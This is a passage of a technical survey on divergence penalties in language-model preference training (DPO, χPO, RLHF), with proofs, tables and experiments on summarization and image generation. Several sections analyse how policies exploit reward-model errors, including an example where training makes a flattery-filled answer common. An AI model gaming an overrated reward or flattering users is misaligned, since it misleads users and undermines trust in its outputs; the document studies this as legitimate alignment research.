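With total variation, a β below ½ moves all the probability to the bad response, for a loss of 0.5. Between ½ and 1, the policy keeps the safe response at 50% and moves the rest to the bad one. Above 1, the policy stays at the reference, and no setting of β improves on not training.

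Jensen–Shannon does somewhat better. If β is below 0.957, the bad response gets a share of the probability that doesn't shrink to zero as n grows, and if β is above that, the policy stays too close to the reference and gives the fourth response too often. At the best β, it gives the safe response 73% of the time, with a loss of 0.136. More comparisons don't help, because the bad response is beyond its threshold however rare it becomes.

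Under reverse KL, let x = e^(1/(2β)). The probabilities of the safe, bad and remaining responses are then almost exactly in the ratio x : x²/n : 1. If β is at most 1/(2 log n), x is at least n, so the bad response is at least as likely as the safe one and the loss is at least about ¼. If β is 1/log n, x is √n, so the ratio is √n : 1 : 1 and the loss is about 1/√n.

The theorem bounds the loss of χPO at order 1/√n when β is near 1/√n, and the actual loss at that β is about 1/(8√n). Both chi-squared penalties can achieve a smaller loss, as the table shows. For pure chi-squared, a fixed β of ¼ or less is enough. At β = ¼, the fourth response gets zero probability and the bad one gets about 2/n.

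Reverse KL also requires a much more precise choice of β than pure chi-squared. With a million comparisons, reverse KL keeps the loss below 0.01 for β between 0.05 and 0.13, while pure chi-squared does so for β between about 0.00001 and 0.26.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the example requires training to change the policy's parameters for responses that never appear in the data, and that gradient descent would not do this if each response had its own parameter. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on some pairs changes the probabilities of other responses. But the example assumes the worst possible change, which real training may not produce.

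### A lower bound for reverse KL at every penalty weight

The four-response example alone doesn't defeat reverse KL at every β, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt in Appendix A.1. Each prompt occurs half the time, and the reference has the same response probabilities on both. One prompt is the four-response example, which punishes a small β. On the other, the safe response is better than the rest by only

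ζ = log 2 / (2 log n),

and the learned reward is correct. This prompt punishes a large β, because a strong penalty prevents the policy from acting on such a small difference.

If β is at most 1/(2 log n), the first prompt adds at least 1/16 to the policy's average loss over both prompts. If β is larger, e^(ζ/β) is at most 2, so the policy gives the safe response to the second prompt at most two thirds of the time. The average loss is then at least log 2/(16 log n). These losses occur with probability at least 6% if ties between equally likely reward functions are resolved badly. The result covers DPO and DPO+SFT, a popular variant that adds a term for imitating the reference's responses.

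For a million comparisons, ζ is about 0.025. The best β for reverse KL is about 0.07, which gives an average loss of 0.0057. Pure chi-squared with β = 0.0125 has an average loss of about 0.000005, roughly a thousand times smaller.

The KL loss is small in absolute terms and goes to zero as n grows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their construction doesn't show that KL fails forever at large β. The construction matters because the loss shrinks only at a rate of 1/log n. It also changes with n, since ζ gets smaller as the data grow. It therefore shows that no uniform guarantee can beat this rate, but reverse KL may improve faster on any fixed problem.

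These results concern true reward alone. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient when the goal is true reward minus a KL penalty with a fixed weight.

### What a limit on KL does guarantee

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) proves a positive result for reverse KL by assuming more about coverage. It defines global coverage as a single cap on the density ratio of every response under every policy. Local coverage requires the cap only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference is below some limit.

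DPO needs global coverage because it controls the policy only on responses in the data. Suppose there are three responses and the reference policy never produces the third. DPO's implied reward for each of the first two is 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, each gets e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. The reverse KL is then infinite because the reference gives that response zero probability, even though the reward error under the reference is tiny.

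RLHF with a separate reward model avoids this if it measures reverse KL on the policy's own responses. If the learned reward is never larger than R′ in size, the best policy's KL is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues then bound the loss, measured on the KL-penalised objective, by a constant times

(local cap on the density ratio) · √v.

Limiting the KL divergence doesn't by itself cap the density ratio. Song and colleagues point out that a response with probability p under the policy can have a ratio as large as about e^(KL/p). They conjecture that, for this reason, RLHF with a KL penalty has no meaningful single-policy guarantee.

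A reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ is ordinary for a long response. A policy with a reverse KL of only 1 can produce such a response about 0.9% of the time, a density ratio of nearly 10⁴⁸. Without a KL limit, the ratio could reach 10⁵⁰, so the limit lowers the cap by a factor of about a hundred, and the bound is still useless. Local coverage with a small cap is therefore a strong assumption for a language model, although it is much weaker than global coverage in cases where it holds.

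*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same assumption for a method that never computes the gradient of a preference loss. The method tries small random changes to the model's parameters and checks which make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. It then combines the results into an update, which it discards if the reverse KL would rise above a limit.

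Every policy the method produces stays within the KL limit, and its loss relative to the best policy within that limit is at most the local cap times the square root of the error in implied reward gaps. Chen and colleagues state that the KL limit doesn't imply the cap. The version they run on real models merely slows down when an estimate of the divergence per token is high, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

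### Comparisons from another source

The chi-squared guarantee also depends on which policy generated the compared responses, because the transfer lemma needs density ratios relative to that policy. Developers often reuse comparisons of responses from another model, in which case a penalty on π/π_ref may be small for responses that the data hardly cover.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO can then fail. Their example has three responses, and the data cover the best one well. A poor response appears in a single comparison and wins by chance, which happens about 27% of the time if it is one point worse. With at least 9.9% probability, χPO with β up to ⅓ ends up more than 0.15 below the best policy in the class, no matter how many comparisons there are. DPO fails in the same way at every β. The reference isn't far from the best policy in KL divergence, so staying close to it doesn't prevent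 the failure. Rashidinejad and Tian note that this doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who assume that the reference generated the data.

A single reward cannot describe some preferences, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for such preferences, whatever penalty it uses, even if the data cover an optimal policy with density ratios of at most 2.

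## How the curvature of the penalty affects the data needed

With a chi-squared penalty and n samples, the upper bound on the loss in true reward falls like 1/√n. Newer theory measures a policy by true reward minus the penalty, and by that measure the loss can fall like 1/n. The curvature of the generator, f″(u), determines whether it does and whether the data must also cover the best policy.

### Curvature at large density ratios

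The slope f′(u) is the rate at which the penalty increases as probability is added to a response whose density ratio is u, and the curvature f″(u) is how fast that slope rises as the ratio grows. The best policy satisfies β · f′(u) = r − λ. If a rare response's learned reward rises by a small amount Δ, λ hardly changes, so the response's ratio rises by about Δ/(β · f″(u)). Where the curvature is close to zero, a tiny reward error can change the policy a lot.

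The last column of the table is for a rare response that starts with a density ratio of 100 and has its learned reward raised by 0.0005, with β = 0.1.

| Penalty | Curvature f″(u) | Curvature at u = 100 | New density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | 1 | 100.005 |
| Reverse KL | 1/u | 0.01 | 100.5 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1/(2u√u) | 0.0005 | 111 |
| Forward KL | 1/u² | 0.0001 | 200 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(u(1 + u)) | 0.0001 | 202 |
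| Total variation | 0 away from the kink | 0 | – |

If β is doubled for Jensen–Shannon, so that it matches chi-squared and the two KLs near u = 1, the ratio still rises to 134. Total variation has no entry because the best policy under it moves either all of a response's probability or none of it.

A generator is strongly convex if its curvature never drops below some positive number α. Chi-squared and mixed chi-squared are strongly convex with α = 1, but reverse KL is not, because its curvature, 1/u, falls towards zero as u grows. A penalty with a finite slope at infinity, which includes every bounded penalty, cannot be strongly convex. That slope equals the total area under the curvature from u = 1 onwards, and the area would be infinite if the curvature never dropped below α.

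It is enough for the curvature to stay above α at ratios a policy can reach, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes for one of its bounds. The largest such ratio is 1/π_ref(y|x). At that ratio, the curvature is π_ref(y|x) for reverse KL and π_ref(y|x)² for forward KL. For a response with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ under the reference policy, both values are too small to give a useful α in practice.

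### Measuring the gap on the penalised objective

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, ask how many samples a learner needs to get close to the best value of

(average true reward) − β · D_f(π||π_ref).

The penalised gap is the shortfall from that best value, and τ is the largest gap the developer will accept. In the main setting, the reference policy generates the responses and the learner sees a noisy reward for each one, with true rewards between 0 and 1. The results also extend to pairwise comparisons.

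A small penalised gap is easier to achieve than an equally small loss in true reward. Near the maximum of a smoothly curved objective, a small change in the policy hardly lowers the value, so the gap is proportional to the square of the reward error. With n samples, the average squared error falls roughly like 1/n, so order 1/τ samples can be enough to reduce the gap to τ. Without the penalty, the usual requirement is order 1/τ².

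A strong penalty also makes the target easier to reach because it keeps the best policy close to the reference. With a chi-squared penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can beat the reference on the penalised objective by more than 1/(8β). At β = 12.5, the reference is therefore within 0.01 of the optimum without any data.

Penalised gaps are also hard to compare between penalties. Suppose β is 0.05 and the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by one point, though the response is no better than the rest. Reverse KL training gives the response 99.8% of the probability, and the penalised gap is 0.69. Total variation training gives it 100%, but the gap is only 0.05 because the penalty can't exceed β. The two policies are almost identical and have the same true reward.

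### Strongly convex penalties

For strongly convex generators, Zhao and colleagues prove that order

log N / (α · β · τ)

samples are enough, where N is roughly the number of reward functions the learner considers. Coverage doesn't appear in the formula. The method fits the reward by least squares and then maximises the penalised objective, with no further precautions. They also prove a lower bound of the same order.

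The proof uses H*(r), the highest penalised value any policy can achieve under rewards r. If the reward of one response rises slightly, H* rises at a rate equal to the best policy's probability of that response. The best policy for the learned reward is therefore the gradient of H* at that reward. It follows that the penalised gap equals the height of H* at the true reward above the tangent at the learned reward.

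That height depends on how sharply H* bends, and the bend of H* is the inverse of the bend of the penalty. A generator with curvature of at least α keeps the bend of H* in the direction of each response's reward at or below π_ref(y|x)/(αβ). The reference probabilities then act as the weights on the squared errors, and

penalised gap ≤ v/(2αβ),

where v is again the average squared error under the reference. The data come from the reference, so they control v directly, whatever policy training produces. In the one-in-a-million example v is 10⁻⁶, and the gap under chi-squared is at most 0.00001, against 0.69 under reverse KL.

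Coverage returns as soon as we ask about true reward. Take any policy π* that we would like to match. Its penalised value can't exceed the best one, so under chi-squared the trained policy's loss in true reward relative to π* is at most

v/(2β) + β · (C^π* − 1)/2.

The second term is the penalty on π*. When β balances the two terms, v must be at most τ²/(C^π* − 1) to keep the loss below τ. The number of samples needed is therefore of order (C^π* − 1)/τ², as in the guarantee for chi-squared preference optimization.

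With β = 0.1, a penalised gap of 0.01 requires v to be at most 0.002. Getting within 0.01 of the true reward of a policy with a coverage coefficient of 21 requires v to be at most 0.000005, which takes about 400 times as much data. The coverage-free theorem is correct, but it does not account for the reward lost by keeping the policy near the reference.

### Reverse KL and pessimistic rewards

For other smooth penalties, the same calculation gives each squared error a weight of

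π_ref(y|x) / f″(u),

where u is the density ratio of some policy between the best policy for the true reward and the trained one. Under reverse KL, 1/f″(u) is u, so the weight is the probability that this intermediate policy gives the response. If the reward model badly overrates a rare response, the intermediate policy may give it often, and the data say little about the error there. Earlier proofs therefore assumed that the data cover every policy.

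Zhao and colleagues avoid this with a pessimistic reward estimate. They lower each learned reward by a margin that grows with its uncertainty, so that with high probability no response is overrated. As the reward shifts from the true one towards the pessimistic one, the responses with the largest errors then lose probability. The weighted squared error can only fall along the way, so it is largest at the best policy, and the data need to cover only that policy.

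Their Theorem 2.10 requires order

D² · log N / (β · τ)

samples. The coverage measure D² compares how much two candidate reward functions can disagree on the best policy's responses with how much they disagree on the reference's. It allows for generalisation: a response that never appears in the data is still well covered if similar responses determine its reward. Previous results had needed either all-policy coverage or order 1/τ² samples.

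Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Let C_max be a cap on the best policy's largest density ratio. For any algorithm, they construct a problem within this cap that requires at least order

C_max · log N · min(1/(βτ), 1/τ²)

samples when τ is small. The construction works for C_max between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), which is about 12 at β = 0.1. The upper and lower bounds use different measures of coverage, so a gap between them remains. The minimum in the formula also shows when the faster rate disappears: once β is below τ, the penalty is too weak to help and the requirement returns to order 1/τ².

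### Simulations and handwritten digits

The experiments in the same paper compare reverse KL with chi-squared on small problems. In problems with two possible responses, the penalised gap, averaged over 100 runs, fell roughly in proportion to 1/n under both penalties. Under reverse KL, but not chi-squared, the gap also depended on how well the reference covered the best policy.

A larger simulation used rewards that were linear in known features and compared three reference policies. One chose uniformly among all responses, another chose among the four worst 90% of the time, and the third chose among the twenty worst 95% of the time. The gaps for the three policies remained different under reverse KL as the data grew, but became nearly equal under chi-squared once there were enough samples.

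The third test used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. It compared a uniform reference with one that chose a single fixed action half the time and was otherwise uniform. Under reverse KL, the two references gave considerably different results at small sample sizes, but the difference vanished as the data grew. It vanished with less data under chi-squared.

These results match the theory, but the second MNIST reference only halves the probability of the other actions, and none of the tests includes a response with a probability anywhere near 10⁻⁹. All of the tests measure the penalised gap.

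### Learning online

The results so far assume a fixed dataset. In online learning, the policy generates new responses in each round, annotators compare them, and the learner updates the reward model and the policy. Wu and colleagues analyse this setting for a broad class of f-divergences. Their first algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it adds a bonus to the reward of uncertain responses so that the policy tries them.

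They measure regret, the sum of the penalised gaps over T rounds, and prove that it is at most of order

(K/β) · d · log(N · T).

Here d, the eluder dimension, measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier responses can still mispredict a new one. Because of the logarithm, the average gap per round falls almost as fast as 1/T. The penalty's shape enters through K, the largest value of h′/h, where h is the inverse of f′.

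This ratio has a simple meaning. If f′(u) = s, then h(s) = u and h′(s) = 1/f″(u), so

h′/h = 1/(u · f″(u)).

Apart from the factor of 1/β, K is the largest percentage change in a response's probability per unit of reward error, over all responses and all the rewards the learner considers.

A second algorithm samples mostly in proportion to π_ref/f″(u), which favours responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to reward errors. Under reverse KL, this sampling distribution is the current policy. Under forward KL, it favours responses with large density ratios even more strongly. The penalised gap eventually falls like 1/T, with a constant M equal to the largest possible average of 1/f″(u) under the reference.

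| Penalty | K is the largest value of | M is the largest value of |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed chi-squared | 1/(1 + u), below 1 | at most ½ |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2√u | average of 2u√u |
| Forward KL | u | C^π |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 + u | 1 + C^π |

Wu and colleagues show that both constants are 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for mixed chi-squared and at least 1 for forward KL. The explicit values of M for the other penalties, and both entries for squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon, are derived here. Their theorems require an invertible f′ and a best policy that gives every response a positive probability, so they don't cover pure chi-squared or total variation.

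For a penalty with a finite slope, the constants in the regret bound can be very large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and the learner considers a reward function that scores a one-in-a-billion response 1 and everything else 0. Under forward KL, the best policy for that reward gives the response 90% of the probability, so its density ratio is 900 million. Under Jensen–Shannon, the ratio is almost a billion. The regret is still logarithmic in T, but the bound isn't useful in practice until T is in the billions. Under reverse KL, K stays at 1 however rare the response is.

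These are upper bounds, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the constants are necessary. In their simulations, with ten possible responses and five repetitions, mixed chi-squared and the sum of the two KLs both gave smaller gaps than reverse KL, which is consistent with the smaller constants. However, at equal β, mixed chi-squared is three times as strong as reverse KL near u = 1 (their version omits the factor of ½), and the sum of the two KLs is twice as strong. This would also tend to shrink the penalised gap.

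### Fixed data and penalties with a finite slope

Neither Jensen–Shannon nor total variation meets the conditions of the coverage-free theorem, and forward KL doesn't either. A later paper fills the gap for forward KL. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that order

C_max · D² · log N / (β · τ)

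samples are enough with a pessimistic reward estimate, where C_max and D² now describe the best policy under forward KL. Compared with reverse KL, the largest density ratio appears as an extra factor. Their lower bound confirms the dependence on 1/(βτ), but it uses a uniform reference, so it doesn't settle whether the extra factor is necessary.

These results assume that the reference gives every response some probability, and an example with two responses, A and B, shows why. In the example, the reference always gives A, so B never appears in the data. If A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, the best policy under forward KL gives B a probability of 1 − β, for any β below 1. If B's reward is also 0, the best policy never gives B. The data are the same in both cases, so no learner can tell which policy is right.

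Even when every response has positive probability, a finite slope can make C_max very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy's density ratios are at most 11 under chi-squared and about 22,000 under reverse KL. Under forward KL, they can reach 0.9/ε for a response with reference probability ε. Needing data that cover only the best policy therefore helps little if the penalty allows that policy to concentrate on a response that is rare in the data.

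The forward KL proof also extends to Jensen–Shannon. It writes the penalised gap in terms of y, the fraction by which the trained policy gives a response less often than the best policy does. With pessimistic rewards, the bound depends only on positive values of y, where the trained policy's density ratio is below the best policy's ratio, u*. If the curvature never increases with u, it is at least f″(u*) at all these lower ratios. The remaining steps then give

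penalised gap ≤ (2/β) · (average under π_ref of e²/f″(u*)),

where e is the reward error. For forward KL this is the inequality in the 2026 paper. For Jensen–Shannon, which the paper doesn't treat, the weight 1/f″(u*) is u*(1 + u*). The gap still falls like 1/n, but the number of samples can grow with the square of the best policy's largest density ratio.

Rapid growth at large ratios does not guarantee the fast rate either. The same paper gives the example f(u) = (u − 1)⁴, which grows much faster than chi-squared but has zero curvature at u = 1. For this penalty, the paper's method shows only that the gap falls like n^(−2/3), because the penalty barely resists small reward errors near the reference.

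The 1/τ rate is impossible with a total variation penalty. Take two responses, each with reference probability ½, and suppose one is better by either β + s or β − s, for a small s. In the first case the best policy moves all its probability to the better response, and in the second it stays at the reference. Whatever amount a learner moves, its penalised gap is at least s/4 in one of the two cases. Telling the two cases apart takes order 1/s² samples, so guaranteeing a gap of at most τ takes order 1/τ² samples, even though both responses are common.

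No published theorem for fixed data appears to give a fast rate for Jensen–Shannon or total variation penalties. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reviewed the area in October and lists fast rates for bandits and games, all with KL penalties.

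## What experiments on trained models show

The calculations of the best policy assume that training finds it, but a run learns only from the responses it samples. If the reference gives an overrated response once in a billion samples, a run of ten million samples has about a 1% chance of including it. The best policy under a weak penalty might always give that response, yet training would probably never find it.

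### How training reaches rare responses

Limited sampling protects a policy from isolated errors, such as a high score for one meaningless string of tokens. The protection is much weaker when the reward model overrates a feature that many responses share. Suppose an answer has 30 places where a flattering phrase could go, the reference fills each place half the time, and the reward model adds reward for every phrase. The reference would produce an answer with all 30 phrases about once in a billion samples. But most samples contain about 10 to 20 phrases, and those with more score higher, so training raises the chance of a phrase at every place.

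When that chance reaches 60%, the fully flattering answer has a probability of about 1 in 4.5 million. This probability rises to about 1 in 800 when the chance is 80%, and to 21% when it is 95%. Training makes the answer common without having to find it by luck. The small model that Kwa and colleagues trained came to overuse "the" in the same gradual way.

### What the penalty subtracts from each sample

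Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the current policy and raise the probability of those that score better than expected. The advantage, A, measures how much better a response did. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters,

∇(average reward) = average under π of A · ∇log π(y|x).

The divergence is the sum of π_ref · f(π/π_ref) over responses. Differentiating each term gives f′(u) · ∇π, and ∇π equals π · ∇log π, so

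∇D_f = average under π of f′(u) · ∇log π(y|x).

Subtracting β times this from the gradient of the reward has the same effect as replacing each advantage with

A − β · f′(u).

*Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (Chiang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for models that generate images one token at a time. The next table gives the deduction, in multiples of β, for a response that has become u times as likely.

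| Penalty | u = 10 | u = 1,000 | u = 1,000,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Reverse KL | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | none |
| Chi-squared | 9 | 999 | 999,999 | none |

The upper limit is the slope at infinity. Under Jensen–Shannon, making a response another thousand times more likely adds almost nothing to the deduction if the response is already a thousand times more likely than before. Under reverse KL, the same increase adds 6.9β to the deduction.

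How much this matters depends on the size of the advantages. Chiang and colleagues use a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A response one standard deviation above average therefore has an advantage of 1, whatever the scale of the rewards. With β = 0.1, the Jensen–Shannon deduction never exceeds 0.07, so it cannot cancel that advantage. The reverse KL deduction cancels it when u reaches about 22,000, and the chi-squared deduction when u reaches 11.

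Under Jensen–Shannon, the shift eventually stops because the responses that lose probability have a negative deduction. This acts as a bonus that grows without limit as those responses become rarer.

Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the effect of extreme rewards. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.7, however large a reward is. The drawback is that GRPO stretches the differences to the usual scale even when all eight rewards are almost identical, so the pressure to exploit a small error doesn't fade as the policy improves.

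An implementation can also penalise something other than the intended divergence. Wang and colleagues trained models with PPO, another policy-gradient method, and found that training became unstable when they put a Jensen–Shannon or forward KL penalty into the reward. They attribute this to the wide range of values these penalties take. Their objective, as written, subtracts β · f(u) from the reward of each response sampled from π. This averages f(u) under π, whereas an f-divergence averages it under the reference, so the result is a different penalty, with generator u · f(u).

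For Jensen–Shannon, this generator grows like 0.69u², about as fast as chi-squared. At u = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the subtraction is about 69 points, but the correct deduction in the gradient is 0.07. The instability is therefore not evidence against bounded penalties. When Wang and colleagues moved the divergence from the reward to a separate loss, PPO reached a better balance between reward and divergence.

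### Penalties applied token by token

Chiang and colleagues sum a separate divergence for every token. A Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 1.39 at one token, but the total over 500 tokens can reach 693.

The limit matters even less when a shift is spread over many tokens. If each of 500 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 40 billion times more likely. A Jensen–Shannon penalty would deduct 0.69β if applied to the whole response, but 12β in total if applied token by token, compared with 24β under reverse KL. Doubling the Jensen–Shannon weight removes most of that last difference. The limit takes effect only when single tokens become many times more likely, for example when the model inserts a word that is very unlikely there under the reference.

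### Three penalties in image generation

Chiang and colleagues trained two image generators, Janus-7B and LlamaGen, with reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. The reward came from HPS-v2.1, a model that predicts which images people prefer. They scored the results on three sets of prompts, using HPS-v2.1 and three measures not used in training: CLIPScore and VQAScore, which estimate how well an image matches its prompt, and ImageReward, another model of human preferences. The table shows scores averaged over both generators and all three sets of prompts.

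| Measure | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (used in training) | 0.268 | 0.266 | 0.269 |
| CLIPScore | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| ImageReward | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.477 |
| VQAScore | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

On the three measures not used in training, Jensen–Shannon has the best score in 11 of 18 comparisons, usually by a small margin. It trails reverse KL on all four measures for LlamaGen on GenAI-Bench, one of the prompt sets. Chiang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

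They attribute the advantage of Jensen–Shannon to the slope of its generator at u = 1, where a token's probability hasn't changed. That slope is 0, so Jensen–Shannon introduces no "constant offset" for these tokens. The slope is 1 for reverse KL, for which they use the generator u log u, and −1 for forward KL, for which they use −log u. They conclude that Jensen–Shannon is more balanced than the other two.

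Adding a constant to every deduction does not change the exact gradient, because it is the same as adding a multiple of (u − 1) to the generator, which leaves the divergence unchanged. With a limited number of samples, the constant adds noise, and it could add a small bias if training reuses old samples or clips some updates. Subtracting the constant would remove both problems without changing the penalty.

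When the offsets are included, the Jensen–Shannon deduction always lies between those of the two KLs, which Chiang and colleagues take as a sign of balance. Without the offsets, it is the smallest of the three for every token that has become likelier. At equal weight, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is also half as strong as either KL for small changes.

A simpler explanation is therefore that Jensen–Shannon restrained the policy less. It reached a slightly higher average score on the trained reward than reverse KL, and two of the three untrained measures also rose. This is the pattern to expect if training had not yet reached the point where more optimisation does harm. If so, a smaller reverse KL weight might have given the same improvement.

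Forward KL doesn't fit a simple ranking by strength, because it severely penalises lowering a token's probability. A token that has become ten times rarer receives a bonus of 9β under forward KL, 2.3β under reverse KL and 1.7β under Jensen–Shannon. Forward KL's large bonuses may have slowed learning, which would explain why it had the lowest average score on the trained reward.

### How direct preference training raises the margin

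Direct preference training doesn't sample responses from the policy. It takes pairs from a fixed dataset and increases the margin between the preferred and rejected responses,

β · f′(u of the preferred response) − β · f′(u of the rejected response).

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this margin into the probability that the annotator would choose the preferred response. Wang and colleagues call the general method f-DPO, which becomes ordinary DPO when the divergence is reverse KL.

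With Jensen–Shannon, f′(u) never exceeds log 2, so raising the preferred response above its reference probability can add at most β log 2 to the margin. At β = 0.01, that is 0.007, enough to raise the predicted probability from 50% to 50.2%. The rest of the margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability.

The next table shows what it would take to reach a margin of 1 (a predicted probability of 73%) at β = 0.01 by changing only one of the two responses. It includes the chi-squared method χPO and a newer method, SquaredPO, discussed below.

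| Method | Preferred response alone | Rejected response alone |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (reverse KL) | 3 × 10⁴³ times likelier | 3 × 10⁴³ times rarer |
| χPO (mixed chi-squared) | 96 times likelier | 10⁴³ times rarer |
| Jensen–Shannon | impossible | 5 × 10⁴³ times rarer |
| Squared Hellinger | impossible | about 10,000 times rarer |
| Forward KL | impossible | 101 times rarer |
| SquaredPO | impossible | 30 times rarer |

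Real training usually stops well short of some of these changes, but they show which direction each loss favours. Under DPO, raising the preferred response's probability reduces the loss as much as lowering the rejected response's probability by the same factor. Under χPO, raising the preferred response's probability reduces the loss far more than lowering the rejected one's. With Jensen–Shannon, the loss falls mainly through lowering the rejected response's probability, which has to drop about as far as under DPO.

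The table also shows that bounded divergences can have very different effects depending on how they behave near u = 0. Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger are both bounded, but the slope of squared Hellinger falls much faster as a response becomes rare, so a far smaller change produces the same margin.

Wang and colleagues compared several divergences by training the language model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. Alignment accuracy was 67.19% for reverse KL, 66.80% for Jensen–Shannon and 54.30% for forward KL. All the accuracies in their table are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test had 256 examples. In that case, reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by one example and forward KL by 33.

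In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward. For a given divergence from the reference, f-DPO achieved more reward than PPO. The experiment also defined success by the classifier's score, so it cannot show whether a penalty prevents a policy from exploiting reward errors.

### Summarization with DPO and chi-squared

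The clearest experimental evidence for chi-squared comes from a task of summarising Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, separately with χPO and DPO. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a common baseline, and the results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

With a strong penalty (β = 0.05) and one pass through the data, χPO and DPO performed about equally, winning 56.5% and 55.8% of comparisons. With a weak penalty (β = 0.005) and four passes, χPO still won 51.6%, while DPO won 0.5%. Theory suggests that DPO's summaries could deteriorate this way when the penalty is weak and training is long.

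At the same β, the mixed penalty in χPO is twice as strong as DPO's near the reference, so a fair comparison would use β = 0.005 for χPO and β = 0.01 for DPO. A factor of two seems unlikely to explain a gap this large, but only a run at those settings could confirm that.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) repeated the summarization test with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used β = 0.01 for every method and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. They also tested SquaredPO, which uses the generator ½(log u)². This function isn't convex, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of an f-divergence, but it still gives a usable loss.

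| Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO again deteriorated with longer training, and χPO held up much better. SquaredPO stayed steady at 51%, but the starting model would score 50% against itself, so SquaredPO may have avoided damage by changing the model little. Pipano and colleagues used settings that are standard for DPO and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so a smaller β might allow it to improve more. On two general benchmarks, the three methods scored nearly the same after one epoch.

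### When preferred responses become rarer

Direct preference training often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, an effect called probability displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so it improves whenever the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Two summaries of the same post, for example, share many words, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. The lost probability must go to other responses, many of which appear nowhere in the data. Displacement can therefore move probability onto rare responses even without a separate reward model that overrates them.

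In the summarization test, Pipano and colleagues looked at the preferred responses that became less likely during DPO's first epoch. Of these, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.2% of the corresponding group under SquaredPO. In a second test, with a smaller model (Qwen2-0.5B) and a different dataset, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO.

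Huang and colleagues point out the same effect in their four-response example. When β is small and neither rare response appears in the data, DPO lowers the probability of every response that does appear, whereas χPO raises the probability of the safe response.

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to c, the value of u at which the generator is smallest. They show that the usual objective gives the same loss as a restricted one that penalises changes only on responses in the data. If c is at most 1 and some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best policy for the restricted objective gives every response in the data at most c times its reference probability.

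The usual generator of reverse KL, u log u, reaches its minimum at a point c of about 0.37. The minimum is at 0.57 for χPO and at 1 for SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues recommend generators with c of at least 1, which they call displacement-resistant.

The result of this test depends on how the generator is written. Adding a multiple of (u − 1) to the generator moves its minimum but doesn't change the training loss, because it adds the same constant to f′(u) for both responses and the constant cancels from the margin. Reverse KL written as u log u − u + 1 has its minimum at 1, so DPO passes the test with the same loss. Adding u − 1 to SquaredPO's generator moves its minimum to 0.57, so SquaredPO fails. The location of the minimum therefore can't explain why the two methods behave differently in training.

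A better explanation is how quickly f′(u) falls as u approaches zero. Under SquaredPO with β = 0.01, a rejected response has to become only 30 times rarer to produce a margin of 1. Once the margin is large, widening it further barely reduces the loss, so training pushes the pair's probabilities down less strongly. The steep slope also creates strong pressure to restore a preferred response if it becomes rare. Under DPO, the same 30-fold fall in the rejected response adds only 0.034 to the margin, so the downward pressure continues for much longer.

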